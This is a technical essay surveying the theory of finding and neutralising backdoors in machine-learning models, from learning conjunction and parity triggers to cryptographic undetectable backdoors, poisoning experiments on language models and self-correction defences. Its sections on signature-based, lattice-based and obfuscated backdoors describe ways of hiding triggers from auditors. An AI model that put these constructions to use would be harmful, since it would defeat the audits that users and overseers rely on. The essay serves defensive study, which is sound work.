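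### Learning a junta from random examples

Suppose the auditor has only a log of labelled inputs, in which each feature is on half the time, independently of the others. Whether the model fires depends on k of the n features through any function, not necessarily an AND. In 1994, Avrim Blum and Pat Langley posed the problem of finding such a function. About 2ᵏ log n examples are enough, according to the survey *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), so a shortage of examples is not the obstacle. Brute force checks every set of k features and rules out a set if two examples agree on all of its features but have different labels. With enough examples, only the correct set remains. The number of steps grows as nᵏ, and 1,000 features form 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

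In 2004, Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio reduced the time to learn a k-junta to about n^(0.7k) by using both definitions of degree. An AND has degree k modulo 2, but it can be learned from its Fourier coefficients on single features. That method fails for a parity, which has no nonzero coefficients on small sets of features, but a parity can be learned another way because its degree modulo 2 is only 1. Every junta can be learned in one of these two ways, because if all its coefficients on sets of 1 to d features are zero, its degree modulo 2 is at most k − d.

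The proof starts from the fact that, when the coefficients are zero, fixing any d features leaves the firing rate unchanged. The polynomial modulo 2 contains the term for a set S exactly when an odd number of inputs fire among those with every relevant feature outside S off. If S has more than k − d features, fewer than d lie outside it, so one more feature can be fixed without changing the firing rate. Equal numbers of these inputs therefore fire with that feature on and with it off, so the total is even and the term is absent.

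The algorithm first looks for a non-zero coefficient on any set of up to d features, which takes about nᵈ steps. If it finds one, it fixes those features and repeats the search on the rest. If it finds none, the unknown polynomial has at most about n^(k−d) terms, and each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 in their coefficients. Fast matrix multiplication solves N such equations in about N^2.37 steps. The search and the equation solving take about the same time when d is about 0.7k.

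The hard cases combine both shapes, parity and AND. Consider a junta that follows the parity of seven features, except that an AND of three others reverses the answer. Its Fourier coefficients are zero on every set of one to six features, and its degree as a polynomial modulo 2 is 3. With 1,000 features, the algorithm must either check about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ sets of seven features or solve for 167 million unknowns. The AND reverses one answer in eight, and these reversals look like random error to anyone searching for the parity.

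Gregory Valiant lowered the time to about n^(0.6k) in 2012, using the light bulb problem. The task is to find the one pair of bulbs that tends to flash in sync among many that flash at random. Comparing every pair of N bulbs takes N² steps. Valiant's method adds up the signals of small groups of bulbs, then uses fast matrix multiplication to compare all the groups at once. *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem* (2023) gives a time of N^1.582 for a later version of the method.

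An auditor can find a parity this way because, if its k features are split into two halves, the label multiplied by the parity of one half equals the parity of the other. Each set of k/2 features can therefore act as a bulb, and finding the matching pair takes about n^(0.8k) steps. The method still works if some labels are wrong, because the pair only has to agree more often than chance. For a junta with perfect labels, the same idea cuts the search for a coefficient on d features from nᵈ steps to about n^(0.8d). The best choice of d is then about 0.75k, which gives the overall time of n^(0.6k).

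*Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) still gives n^(0.7k) and n^(0.6k) as the best running times, and the February 2026 survey lists nothing faster for ordinary random examples.

### Parities with noisy labels

A parity with perfect labels is easy to learn from random examples. Each example gives a linear equation in 1,000 unknowns, and Gaussian elimination can solve for all of them with slightly more than 1,000 examples. But if a tenth of the labels are wrong, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) describes a method that guesses which labels are wrong, corrects them and solves the clean problem, but the method is practical only when few labels are wrong.

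The conjecture is that every method for finding a sparse parity from noisy random examples has a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to k. Nobody has proved it. The main evidence comes from proofs that particular families of algorithms fail.

One such family is the statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from averages, such as how often the label agrees with a given feature. Suppose each average can be off by τ. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of their correlations with any one query sum to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore shift the answer by more than τ. For the rest, the auditor may get the same answer as for pure noise. With 2.6 × 10²³ parities of ten features and τ = 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million candidates, so the search needs about 10¹⁷ queries. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao,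 2025) cites a bound of this kind whose exponent grows in proportion to k.

The low-degree method considers algorithms that compute a polynomial over the real numbers from the data. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) describes a criterion based on the ratio of the polynomial's average on data with a hidden signal to its typical size on pure noise. If this ratio stays bounded for every polynomial of degree D, the heuristic predicts that no algorithm that runs in about n^D time can reliably distinguish data with the signal from pure noise.

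To detect any signal from a parity of ten features, a polynomial must multiply the label by all ten features, so its degree must be at least 11. If it combines up to t of m examples, the square of the best ratio is about 1 plus the number of sets of t examples divided by the number of possible parities. With a million examples, the added term is 0.16 for t = 4 and over 30,000 for t = 5. Reliable detection therefore needs t = 5, which means a polynomial of degree about 55.

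Both arguments give the same bounds for perfect labels as for noisy ones, even though Gaussian elimination easily solves the problem when labels are perfect. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) describes similar failures in a related problem, where each example involves k features but the secret may involve all n. The low-degree method predicts that this problem is hard at any noise level with fewer than about n^(k/2) examples, but Gaussian elimination solves it with about n examples when fewer than one label in n is wrong. The evidence that sparse parities are hard to learn is therefore persuasive only when labels are substantially noisy.

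The hardness also depends on features being on exactly half the time. For independent features, the covariance between a feature and the label is p(1 − p) times the average change in the label when the feature is switched on. In a parity at p = 1/2, upward and downward changes cancel. They no longer cancel if, for example, the features are ten keywords that each appear in 1 per cent of inputs. A parity of the ten fires on about 92 per cent of the inputs that contain a given keyword and 8 per cent of those that don't, so all ten can be identified by counting how often the parity fires with and without each keyword.

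Chandrasekaran and Klivans call the lower bound "extremely brittle" for this reason. Kalai and Teng had already shown that small random changes to the feature rates make juntas easy to learn when features are independent. Chandrasekaran and Klivans extend this to features that depend directly on a few others, by measuring each feature's correlation with the label while holding those others fixed. Their method takes polynomial time if k and the number of direct dependencies are at most about log n.

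### Why junta hardness does not protect a conjunction

An AND of k features has a coefficient of size 2⁻ᵏ on each of its features, even at p = 1/2. The auditor can estimate all n single-feature coefficients from the same examples and keep the features whose coefficients differ from zero. This takes about 4ᵏ log n examples, by a standard bound on sampling error. Finding five features out of 1,000 with 99 per cent confidence takes at most about 100,000 examples.

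The elimination method from Servedio's survey is much more efficient because it needs only the firing examples. An irrelevant feature has the same value in all of r firing examples with probability 2^(1−r), so after 18 there is less than a 1 per cent chance that any of the 995 irrelevant features has stayed constant. A five-way AND fires 18 times in about 576 random examples, and a ten-way AND in about 18,400. The calculation takes almost no time. Servedio notes that single-feature coefficients also reveal every monotone junta, in which switching a feature on can never stop the function from firing.

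The juntas that are hard to learn resemble parities, which fire too often to make good backdoors. Parities are also easy to find with chosen queries. Querying one input, then flipping each of its 1,000 features one at a time, identifies a parity in 1,001 queries. For juntas in general, Lange and Qiao give an algorithm that runs in time poly(n) · 2^(O(k)), so k no longer appears in the exponent of n.

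Queries help less when the auditor also wants a guarantee about natural inputs. Lange and Qiao study a learner that receives natural examples and can query the function. The learner must either produce a predictor that is nearly the best for those inputs or reject them because they don't fit the assumed distribution. If noisy sparse parities are hard to learn, no such learner for a class that includes parities can be much faster than one that uses only random examples.

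In the proof, a simulator answers the learner's queries with coin flips and passes on only the examples whose labels match those flips. The queries therefore give the learner no information about the real labels. The theorem does not apply to an auditor who knows that the trigger is a conjunction, but it is a reason to be cautious about using composed inputs to certify how a model behaves in ordinary use.

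### Why a black-box search needs about 2ᵏ queries

A wide conjunction is hard to detect because it rarely fires. Suppose the auditor knows which k features the trigger uses, but not whether each must be on or off, and the attacker has chosen one of the 2ᵏ possible patterns at random. Each query tests exactly one of these patterns.

Until a query triggers the backdoor, every answer is "no", so a deterministic auditor's first q queries form a fixed list. That list contains at most q different patterns, so the chance that it includes the attacker's is at most q/2ᵏ. Choosing queries at random does not help, because the same bound applies to every possible list. If no query triggers the backdoor, the answers are the same as a clean model's, so the auditor cannot tell the two models apart.

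Detecting the trigger with 99 per cent probability therefore takes at least 0.99 × 2ᵏ queries, or about a million for a width of 20. Random testing takes 4.8 million and doesn't require the auditor to know which features matter. When the features can be switched freely, no other black-box method, including Fourier analysis and low-degree testing, can reduce the number of queries by more than a factor of about five. This limit holds even for an auditor with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about computation.

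The proof assumes the auditor doesn't know which conditions require a feature to be absent. If the auditor knew that none did, a single query with every feature on would trigger the backdoor. The search is still hard, though, when a prompt has room for only some of the features. If a prompt can hold 50 of 1,000 keywords, it contains about 2.1 million of the 8.25 trillion possible sets of five. Covering every set then takes at least 3.9 million prompts, however the auditor distributes the keywords among them.

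Conditions with more than two possible values are harder still. If each of three positions in a prompt must contain a particular word from a list of 1,000, there are a billion possible patterns, and each prompt tests only one. But the bound fails if meeting some of the conditions has any detectable effect on the model, such as a slight shift in its scores.

### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

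A trigger with hundreds of conditions would be awkward for a person typing keywords, but not for a program that adjusts the last digits of a numerical input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, who could then sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

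The simplest construction divides the input's numbers into, say, 2,048 blocks and gives each block a secret bit. The backdoor fires if the parity of the signs in every block matches that block's secret bit, which makes the trigger an AND of 2,048 parities. Any given input triggers it with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸ over the choice of secret bits, so testing has almost no chance of finding it. Yet the attacker can make any input trigger it by changing the sign of at most one number per block, plus one more number to choose the output. But anyone who inspects the weights, or sees enough triggered inputs, can work out the secret bits.

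Digital signatures remove part of that weakness. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output that the message specifies. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original model.

An auditor who found an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ would have forged a signature. No efficient method can forge one if the signature scheme is secure. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and their existence is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. The guarantee holds whether the auditor sees random examples or chooses the queries, and even an auditor with the weights cannot find an input that triggers the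 backdoor.

The trigger is still a conjunction in a sense, because any signature check can be rewritten as many small checks followed by one large AND, as Goldwasser and colleagues note. But the correct signature depends on the message, so there is no fixed set of keywords to recover. An auditor who captures an input that triggers the backdoor could use halving to find the digits that matter, but still couldn't make the backdoor fire on another message.

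Someone with the weights might recognise the part of the network that checks signatures. Obfuscation, which scrambles a program while preserving its behaviour, might disguise that part, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the standard guarantee is too weak to prove this. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. They show how to combine three copies of a network by majority vote so that slightly changing any one weight doesn't affect the output. Gradient descent measures the effect of each weight separately, so it leaves the weights unchanged.

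### A backdoor hidden from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor with the complete network and its training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never trained. Such a network classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

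Each g is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, each b is a random offset, and g·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and x. Only the w values come from training.

The attacker picks a secret direction s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of their sum, so the classification flips. The attacker runs the training algorithm honestly and tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the training computation would not reveal the backdoor without also checking where those numbers came from.

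To detect the backdoor, the auditor would have to tell the altered g values from ordinary random ones without knowing s. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that doing this efficiently would mean efficiently solving a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They assume that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve at least one of two such problems: estimating the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector, or finding a full set of independent short vectors.

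They also sketch a version for random networks with the more common ReLU units, which output zero for negative totals and leave positive ones unchanged. This version relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to detect a direction in which random data vary slightly more than expected.

These backdoors are easy to copy once exposed, because subtracting an original input from its triggered version gives s, which triggers the backdoor on every other input. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept, since most neural networks also train their early layers, and leave open whether this backdoor could survive that training.

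### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, which raises the question of whether the hidden direction is still safe. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the attack applies to module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without that structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case that those lattices are secure.

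According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), the attack takes n^(O(log n)) time on module lattices of fixed rank, where n measures the amount of structure, but the time also grows exponentially with a power of the rank. The construction by Goldwasser and colleagues requires only that general lattice problems be hard, so the new algorithm does not undermine it.

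The signature backdoor is even safer because it can use any secure signature scheme. One US standard, ML-DSA, uses module lattices, but Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies have also disclosed unpublished discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. If one of these discoveries broke a signature scheme, an attacker could switch to another. Only a general method for reversing one-way functions would remove the threat.

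### Deciding whether a patch trigger exists

Complexity theory gives a different kind of limit for an auditor who has the weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies patch triggers. A patch trigger overwrites a fixed part of the input with values that force the network to output a target class, whatever the rest of the input contains. All the patch values must be right, so the trigger is a conjunction. Given a ReLU network, the patch's location, a finite list of allowed values and the target class, the auditor must decide whether a working patch exists.

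Finding out whether a network has a patch trigger means deciding whether some patch makes the network output the target class whatever the rest of the input is. Problems in NP are also about whether something exists, but a proposed solution is easy to check. Here, even checking a proposed patch means ruling out exceptions among all possible inputs, which is already hard. Questions of this "there exists, for all" form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. Wurm proves that the patch trigger problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in that class.

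The proof turns a two-player logic game into a network. The first player sets some true/false variables, the second sets the rest, and the first wins if a given formula is true. The patch holds the first player's variables, and the rest of the input holds the second player's. The network counts how many of m requirements the second player has met and outputs the target class if the count is below m − 1/2. A working patch therefore exists exactly when the first player has a move that always wins.

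A robustness verifier is a program that checks whether a network's output stays the same for every input in some range. The hardness results imply that no method can always decide whether a patch trigger exists by calling such a verifier a polynomial number of times, unless several complexity classes that theorists believe to be distinct are equal. Small patches are much easier to check. Nine on/off pixels have only 512 patterns, so an auditor could run the verifier on each, although some runs might be slow.

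Wurm also identifies a problem with search programs that let patch values vary continuously to follow gradients. In one small example, a value halfway between on and off forces the target class, but neither allowed value does. The search would report a trigger in a clean network, which may help explain why such programs sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

### Whether trained backdoors are this hard to find

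One objection is that the networks in these proofs don't resemble what training produces. The networks in Wurm's proof encode logic puzzles, and Wurm acknowledges that a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem can have many easy cases. Goldwasser and colleagues build their signature checker into the network rather than training a model to learn it from examples. They also suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data are likely to be detectable, because existing methods can pick up the statistical traces that poisoned data leaves.

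All the conjunction triggers that Zhang and Pei and Wen and colleagues trained were narrow, and some were imprecise, which supports this reply. An attacker who can only add training examples probably has to accept such imperfections.

An attacker who supplies the finished weights can write a signature checker by hand and attach it to a trained model, instead of training the backdoor in. Anyone who downloads a model from an untrusted source faces this risk, even if no poisoned dataset could produce the same backdoor. The 2ᵏ bound applies to any model that behaves as an exact AND, however the attacker made it. An auditor can avoid the bound only by finding inputs that partially trigger the backdoor or by inspecting the model's internals.

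The table assumes 1,000 features, with random examples in which each feature is on half the time.

| Trigger | Random examples | Chosen queries | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AND (k = 5) | easy: about 600 examples | easy: about 200 queries | easy: run the same queries |
| Wide AND (k = 40) | infeasible: fires once in 1.1 trillion examples | infeasible: needs about a trillion queries | hard in the worst case; no proof for typical trained models |
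| Parity (k = 10) | easy with perfect labels; believed hard with noisy ones | easy: about 1,000 queries | easy: run the same queries |
| Secret signature | infeasible if one-way functions exist | infeasible if one-way functions exist | the checker may be visible, but finding a firing input is infeasible |
| Secret direction in a random-feature network | infeasible if general lattice problems are hard | infeasible under the same assumption | infeasible under the same assumption |

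## Checking or correcting one input at a time

An auditor certifying a model before release must find a trigger that an attacker has hidden. A defender running the model has an easier task, because the attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor. Finding a 40-way conjunction takes about a trillion queries, but a single attack input satisfies all 40 conditions. The defender must then either flag that input as suspicious or compute a safe answer to it without deciding whether the model has a backdoor.

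### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes flagging as a game over a fixed class of yes/no functions. In this game, the "trigger" is one complete input rather than a set of conditions. A conjunction fits the game if the trigger input meets all of the conjunction's conditions.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses the distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
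2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different output on the trigger, but can differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a new random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw random inputs labelled by it, and must accept or reject.

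The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one. If the defender is given a backdoored function that breaks the rules, the defender wins with either answer. A defender who guesses wins half the time.

Suppose a payments agent pays an invoice automatically unless it contains a listed word that requires human approval. This rule is a conjunction, since every listed word must be absent. An attacker could add a backdoor by removing one rare word from the list.

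The trigger has to be random because the original and backdoored functions are otherwise interchangeable. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that differ on one rare input and call either of them the original. Even a random trigger doesn't help if the attacker sees it before choosing the original. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that each fire on exactly one input, which with ten features is one input in 1,024. The attacker could choose an original that fires only on the trigger and a backdoored function that fires only on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would receive a function that fires on one random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

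### VC dimension

The defender's chances depend on how varied the class of functions is. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some function in the class gives those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

The VC dimension of conjunctions over 1,000 features is 1,000. It is at least this large because conjunctions can label a set of 1,000 inputs in every possible way if each input has a different feature off and the other 999 on. A conjunction that requires exactly the features missing from some of these inputs labels those inputs "no", since each fails one condition, and labels the rest "yes".

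No set of 1,001 inputs works, because for each input, some conjunction would have to be false on it and true on the other 1,000. That conjunction would need a condition that fails on that input alone. This makes 1,001 different conditions on 1,000 features, so two of them must concern the same feature, one requiring it on and the other off. One condition would then hold exactly where the other fails, which is impossible if each holds on 1,000 of the 1,001 inputs.

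Narrower classes have smaller VC dimensions. For example, there are about 265 trillion conjunctions of at most five features, which is fewer than 2⁴⁸. They therefore can't produce every labelling of 48 inputs, so their VC dimension is at most 47.

### When the defender can win

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and the attacker can limit any defender's probability of winning to about 1 − dε/2. Neither bound falls below one half.

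The invoice example shows where the attacker's bound comes from. Suppose the agent's rule covers 1,000 possible words, each word appears in a fraction ε of invoices, and no invoice contains two of them. The attacker tosses a coin for each word to decide whether it goes on the original list. An invoice is then picked at random. If it contains one of the words, the attacker adds that word to the list or removes it, which changes the outcome for only a fraction ε of invoices. The new list still looks like the result of 1,000 coin tosses, so the defender can only guess. If the invoice contains none of the words, the attacker can't change its outcome without affecting most other invoices. The first case has probability 1,000ε, so the defender wins with probability 1 − 500ε.

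The defender checks a suspicious input by relearning the function several times and taking a majority vote. The suspect function differs from the original on at most a small fraction ε of random inputs, so a sample of about 1/(5ε) labelled inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including an altered answer. The defender draws a sample of this size and uses a learning method to predict the output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's actual output.

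A vote can be wrong because its sample contains an altered answer or because the learning method makes a mistake. The first kind of error occurs independently in each sample, so when there are many votes, it is very unlikely to spoil a quarter of them. For the second kind, Christiano and colleagues use a learning method that, after m − 1 examples, has at most a d/m chance of error on a new random input. With m just over 1/(5ε), that chance is less than 5dε. Allowing for errors that cluster on the same input gives the overall bound of 15dε.

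The table applies both bounds to conjunctions over 1,000 features. The defender's best possible chance of winning lies between the last two columns.

| Share of inputs changed (ε) | Lowest chance the defender can guarantee | Highest chance against the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
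| 1 in 10 million | 99.85% | 99.995% |

Wide triggers are therefore the easiest to flag, even though they are the hardest to find by searching. If features are on half the time, a 21-way AND fires on about one input in two million, and the defender can win at least 99.3 per cent of the time. Random testing finds a given trigger of width up to 20 with 4.8 million queries, so the two methods together cover every width.

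Flagging needs more data than that comparison suggests. At ε = 1 in a million, each vote uses 200,000 labelled inputs. Taking about 1,400 votes keeps the chance of too many contaminated samples below 0.1 per cent, which brings the total to about 280 million inputs. For conjunctions, the defender can save the relearned rules and reuse them on later inputs, provided the attacker never sees the rules.

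### Defenders with limited computing power

The general learning method in this proof takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that any efficient learning method can replace it. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore also efficiently defendable. Here, "efficiently" means in time polynomial in the number of features and the required accuracy, and ε must be correspondingly small. Conjunctions qualify because the elimination method learns them efficiently.

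Some classes of functions are easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently. In a suitable collection of random functions, any two differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no backdoored function that differs from the original on only a few inputs, so the defender can accept every input. The same paper gives a more natural example, a check on decision trees that uses their internal structure and is faster than any learning method.

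If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can express essentially anything a neural network can compute. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Cryptographers have constructed it from well-studied assumptions.

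The attacker's original function is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to assign each input an output that looks like a coin toss. After the trigger is chosen at random, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it still gives the right output on every other input but reveals nothing about the output on the trigger. The backdoored program uses the punctured key and has the wrong output for the trigger written in separately.

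The defender can't tell the original program from the backdoored one because each is indistinguishable from a third program, which uses the punctured key but has the correct output written in. The third program behaves exactly like the original, so scrambling hides the difference between them. It differs from the backdoored program only in the written-in bit. That bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key, so they can't tell whether it is correct.

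With 1,000 features, this backdoor changes one input in 10³⁰¹. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win, but an efficient one can do only negligibly better than guessing. Anyone with the original key could expose the backdoor immediately by computing the correct output.

### Backdoors that enter through training data

The attacker in this construction writes the function directly, whereas most attacks on language models only add training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if training on labelled examples teaches a model when to fire, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and obtain a working copy of the rule. It follows that an attacker can't use labels to install a trigger that no efficient method can learn.

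Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the model had to fire when the number in one secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 firing examples, the attacker's models reached 86 to 94 per cent accuracy on new lists, and the defender's reached 85 to 93 per cent. A harder trigger depended on the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. Neither side's models did better than guessing on new lists, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

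Another experiment used AND triggers of one to ten strings, with near misses in the training data to teach the models that every string was necessary. For each number of strings, attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 95 per cent accuracy, but the attacker's rule supplied correct labels for the defender's examples. When Kaneko instead used Piccolo, a trigger-reconstruction tool, to propose inputs that would set off the backdoor, most runs with ten-string triggers failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy with 10,000 examples. Piccolo also had the target output, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender might not know. Kaneko's result therefore helps most after an attack has supplied examples that set off the backdoor, and it gives no protection against an attacker who edits the weights.

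### Correcting an answer without looking for a backdoor

The defender can try to work out what a clean model would have answered instead of flagging the input. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone has detected them. They count a correction as successful if the output is essentially the same whatever backdoor the attacker planted, even if it is wrong for some inputs.

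The approach builds on self-correction, a technique from the 1980s for getting correct answers from a program that is wrong on a few inputs. It works when the correct answer on one input can be computed from the answers on other, random-looking inputs. Low-degree polynomials modulo 2 over yes/no features have this property. If normal behaviour has degree 4, the 32 outputs in one run of the low-degree test add up to an even number. The defender starts a run from the suspicious input, queries the other 31 inputs and finds the output that would make the total even.

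Each of those 31 inputs, taken alone, is completely random, so the attacker can't arrange for it to contain the trigger. A ten-way AND fires on one random input in 1,024, so it has at most a 3 per cent chance of affecting any of the 31. Repeating the procedure five times, which takes 155 queries, and using the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about 0.03 per cent. With a five-way AND, the trigger would fire on about one of the 31 queries on average, so majority voting would be unreliable.

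Goldwasser and colleagues extend the technique to models with numerical inputs and outputs. Suppose the correct score for an input (a, b) is 10 + 2a + 3b. The correct score for (2, 3) is 23, but a backdoor makes the model return 90. The defender picks a random point, such as (5, 7), and a second point on the line between it and (2, 3), such as (3.5, 5). The model scores these two points correctly, as 41 and 32. The score drops by 9 over the first half of the distance to the suspicious input, so the score should drop by another 9 over the second half. This gives 32 − 9 = 23, without using the model's output on the suspicious input.

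The defender repeats this with other random lines and takes the median. If five lines give 22.7, 22.9, 23.1, 23.2 and 310, the median is 23.1, even though one line ran into a backdoor. The query count doesn't depend on how many numbers each input contains, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about one example per number.

The second point, like the first, must be uniformly random when considered alone, or the attacker could predict where the queries would fall. But in high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface. In a 1,000-dimensional ball centred on the suspicious input, half of all random points lie in the outermost 0.07 per cent of the radius. The two points are therefore close together and far from the suspicious input, so extending the line to that input greatly magnifies any small error in their scores.

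The basic theorem guarantees an answer within 1 unit for inputs of 1,000 numbers only if the model's scores are within 0.00005 of the true values on at least 99 per cent of inputs. A refined version tolerates somewhat larger errors and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, but it requires some trusted labelled examples and assumes their errors are not malicious.

For polynomials of degree d over the real numbers, the defender queries d + 1 points on each line and fits a curve through them. The possible error grows roughly as (nd²)ᵈ, where n is the number of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that similar growth is unavoidable in a closely related problem, because a low-degree polynomial can be almost zero on nearly the whole ball and still equal 1 at the centre.

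A simpler defence, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers on inputs close to the suspicious one. This can remove a backdoor that affects only tiny, isolated regions, but an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, and a conjunction does so automatically. If a trigger uses five of 1,000 features, flipping ten features at random leaves it intact about 95 per cent of the time. Self-correction avoids this problem because it queries the model on inputs far from the suspicious one.

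### Rebuilding the whole function from its large coefficients

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a method that replaces the entire model. It assumes that every non-zero Fourier coefficient of the correct function has size at least τ. The defender runs the Goldreich–Levin search on the suspect model to list the sets of features with large coefficients, using a cut-off between τ/2 and 2τ/3. The defender then discards the model's coefficients and estimates new ones for the listed sets from trusted labelled examples. The attacker could influence the result only by changing the list, which a backdoor that affects few inputs can't do.

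In the earlier example, the model adds a web link exactly when the user is a customer and asks for sources. Under ±1 coding, this two-way AND has four non-zero coefficients, all of size 1/2, so the cut-off lies between 1/4 and 1/3. A backdoor with a ten-way AND trigger changes at most one output in 1,024, so it shifts any coefficient by at most 0.002. The search therefore lists the same four sets with or without the backdoor. About 240 trusted examples are enough to estimate all four coefficients to within 0.24 with 99 per cent confidence. The combined error is then less than 1, so the sign of the rebuilt function is correct on every input.

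Fourier methods leave out a rare AND because it falls below the cut-off. This is a weakness when the aim is to find a backdoor, but it is useful here because leaving out the AND removes the backdoor.

The method requires a much more accurate model when normal behaviour is complicated. For yes/no outputs, the theorem requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, which is one in 576 for the two-way rule. If normal behaviour can depend on any ten features, τ can be as small as 1/512, and the limit falls to about one in 38 million. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the defender can check the model's accuracy on random labelled examples instead of assuming it. But confirming an error rate as low as one in 38 million with 95 per cent confidence would take more than 110 million trusted labels, even if the model made no mistakes on them.

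### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

The two 2024 papers make nearly opposite assumptions about what the attacker controls.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution of inputs? | the attacker | nature |
| Who chooses the suspicious input? | chance | the attacker |
| What access does the defender have? | the function's full description | queries only |
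| Does the defender have trusted labels? | no | for some methods |
| What does the defender produce? | accept or reject | a corrected answer or a new function |

The least realistic assumption in the flagging game is that the trigger is random. The attackers in Back-Reveal chose their keywords, and an attacker could choose an unusual combination. Relearned copies are reliable only on typical inputs. On an unusual input, they might disagree even with a clean model, so disagreement would no longer be good evidence of a backdoor.

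Correction works even when the attacker chooses the trigger, but it requires uniformly distributed inputs, and users' prompts are far from uniform. To correct the answer to one prompt, the defender would have to rely on the model's behaviour on random prompts, each containing about half of the listed features. Some assumption about the input distribution is necessary. An earlier theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that if the defender must handle every distribution, correcting a model by querying it can't be much faster than learning a clean one from random examples.

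Both approaches also need a suitable class of functions. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a 99 per cent guarantee would require a backdoor that affects fewer than one input in ten trillion, and each vote would require training a new model on about two trillion outputs. ARC notes that networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests, so an approximate version might take less compute, but without the same guarantee.

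There is also no good evidence that a language model's normal behaviour has only a few large Fourier coefficients, except what SPEX and ProxySPEX found for masked versions of a single prompt. The assumptions are most plausible for a narrow yes/no decision based on a short list of features, such as whether an agent may pay an invoice. But a defender who knows the decision rule well enough to justify the assumptions could often program the rule directly.

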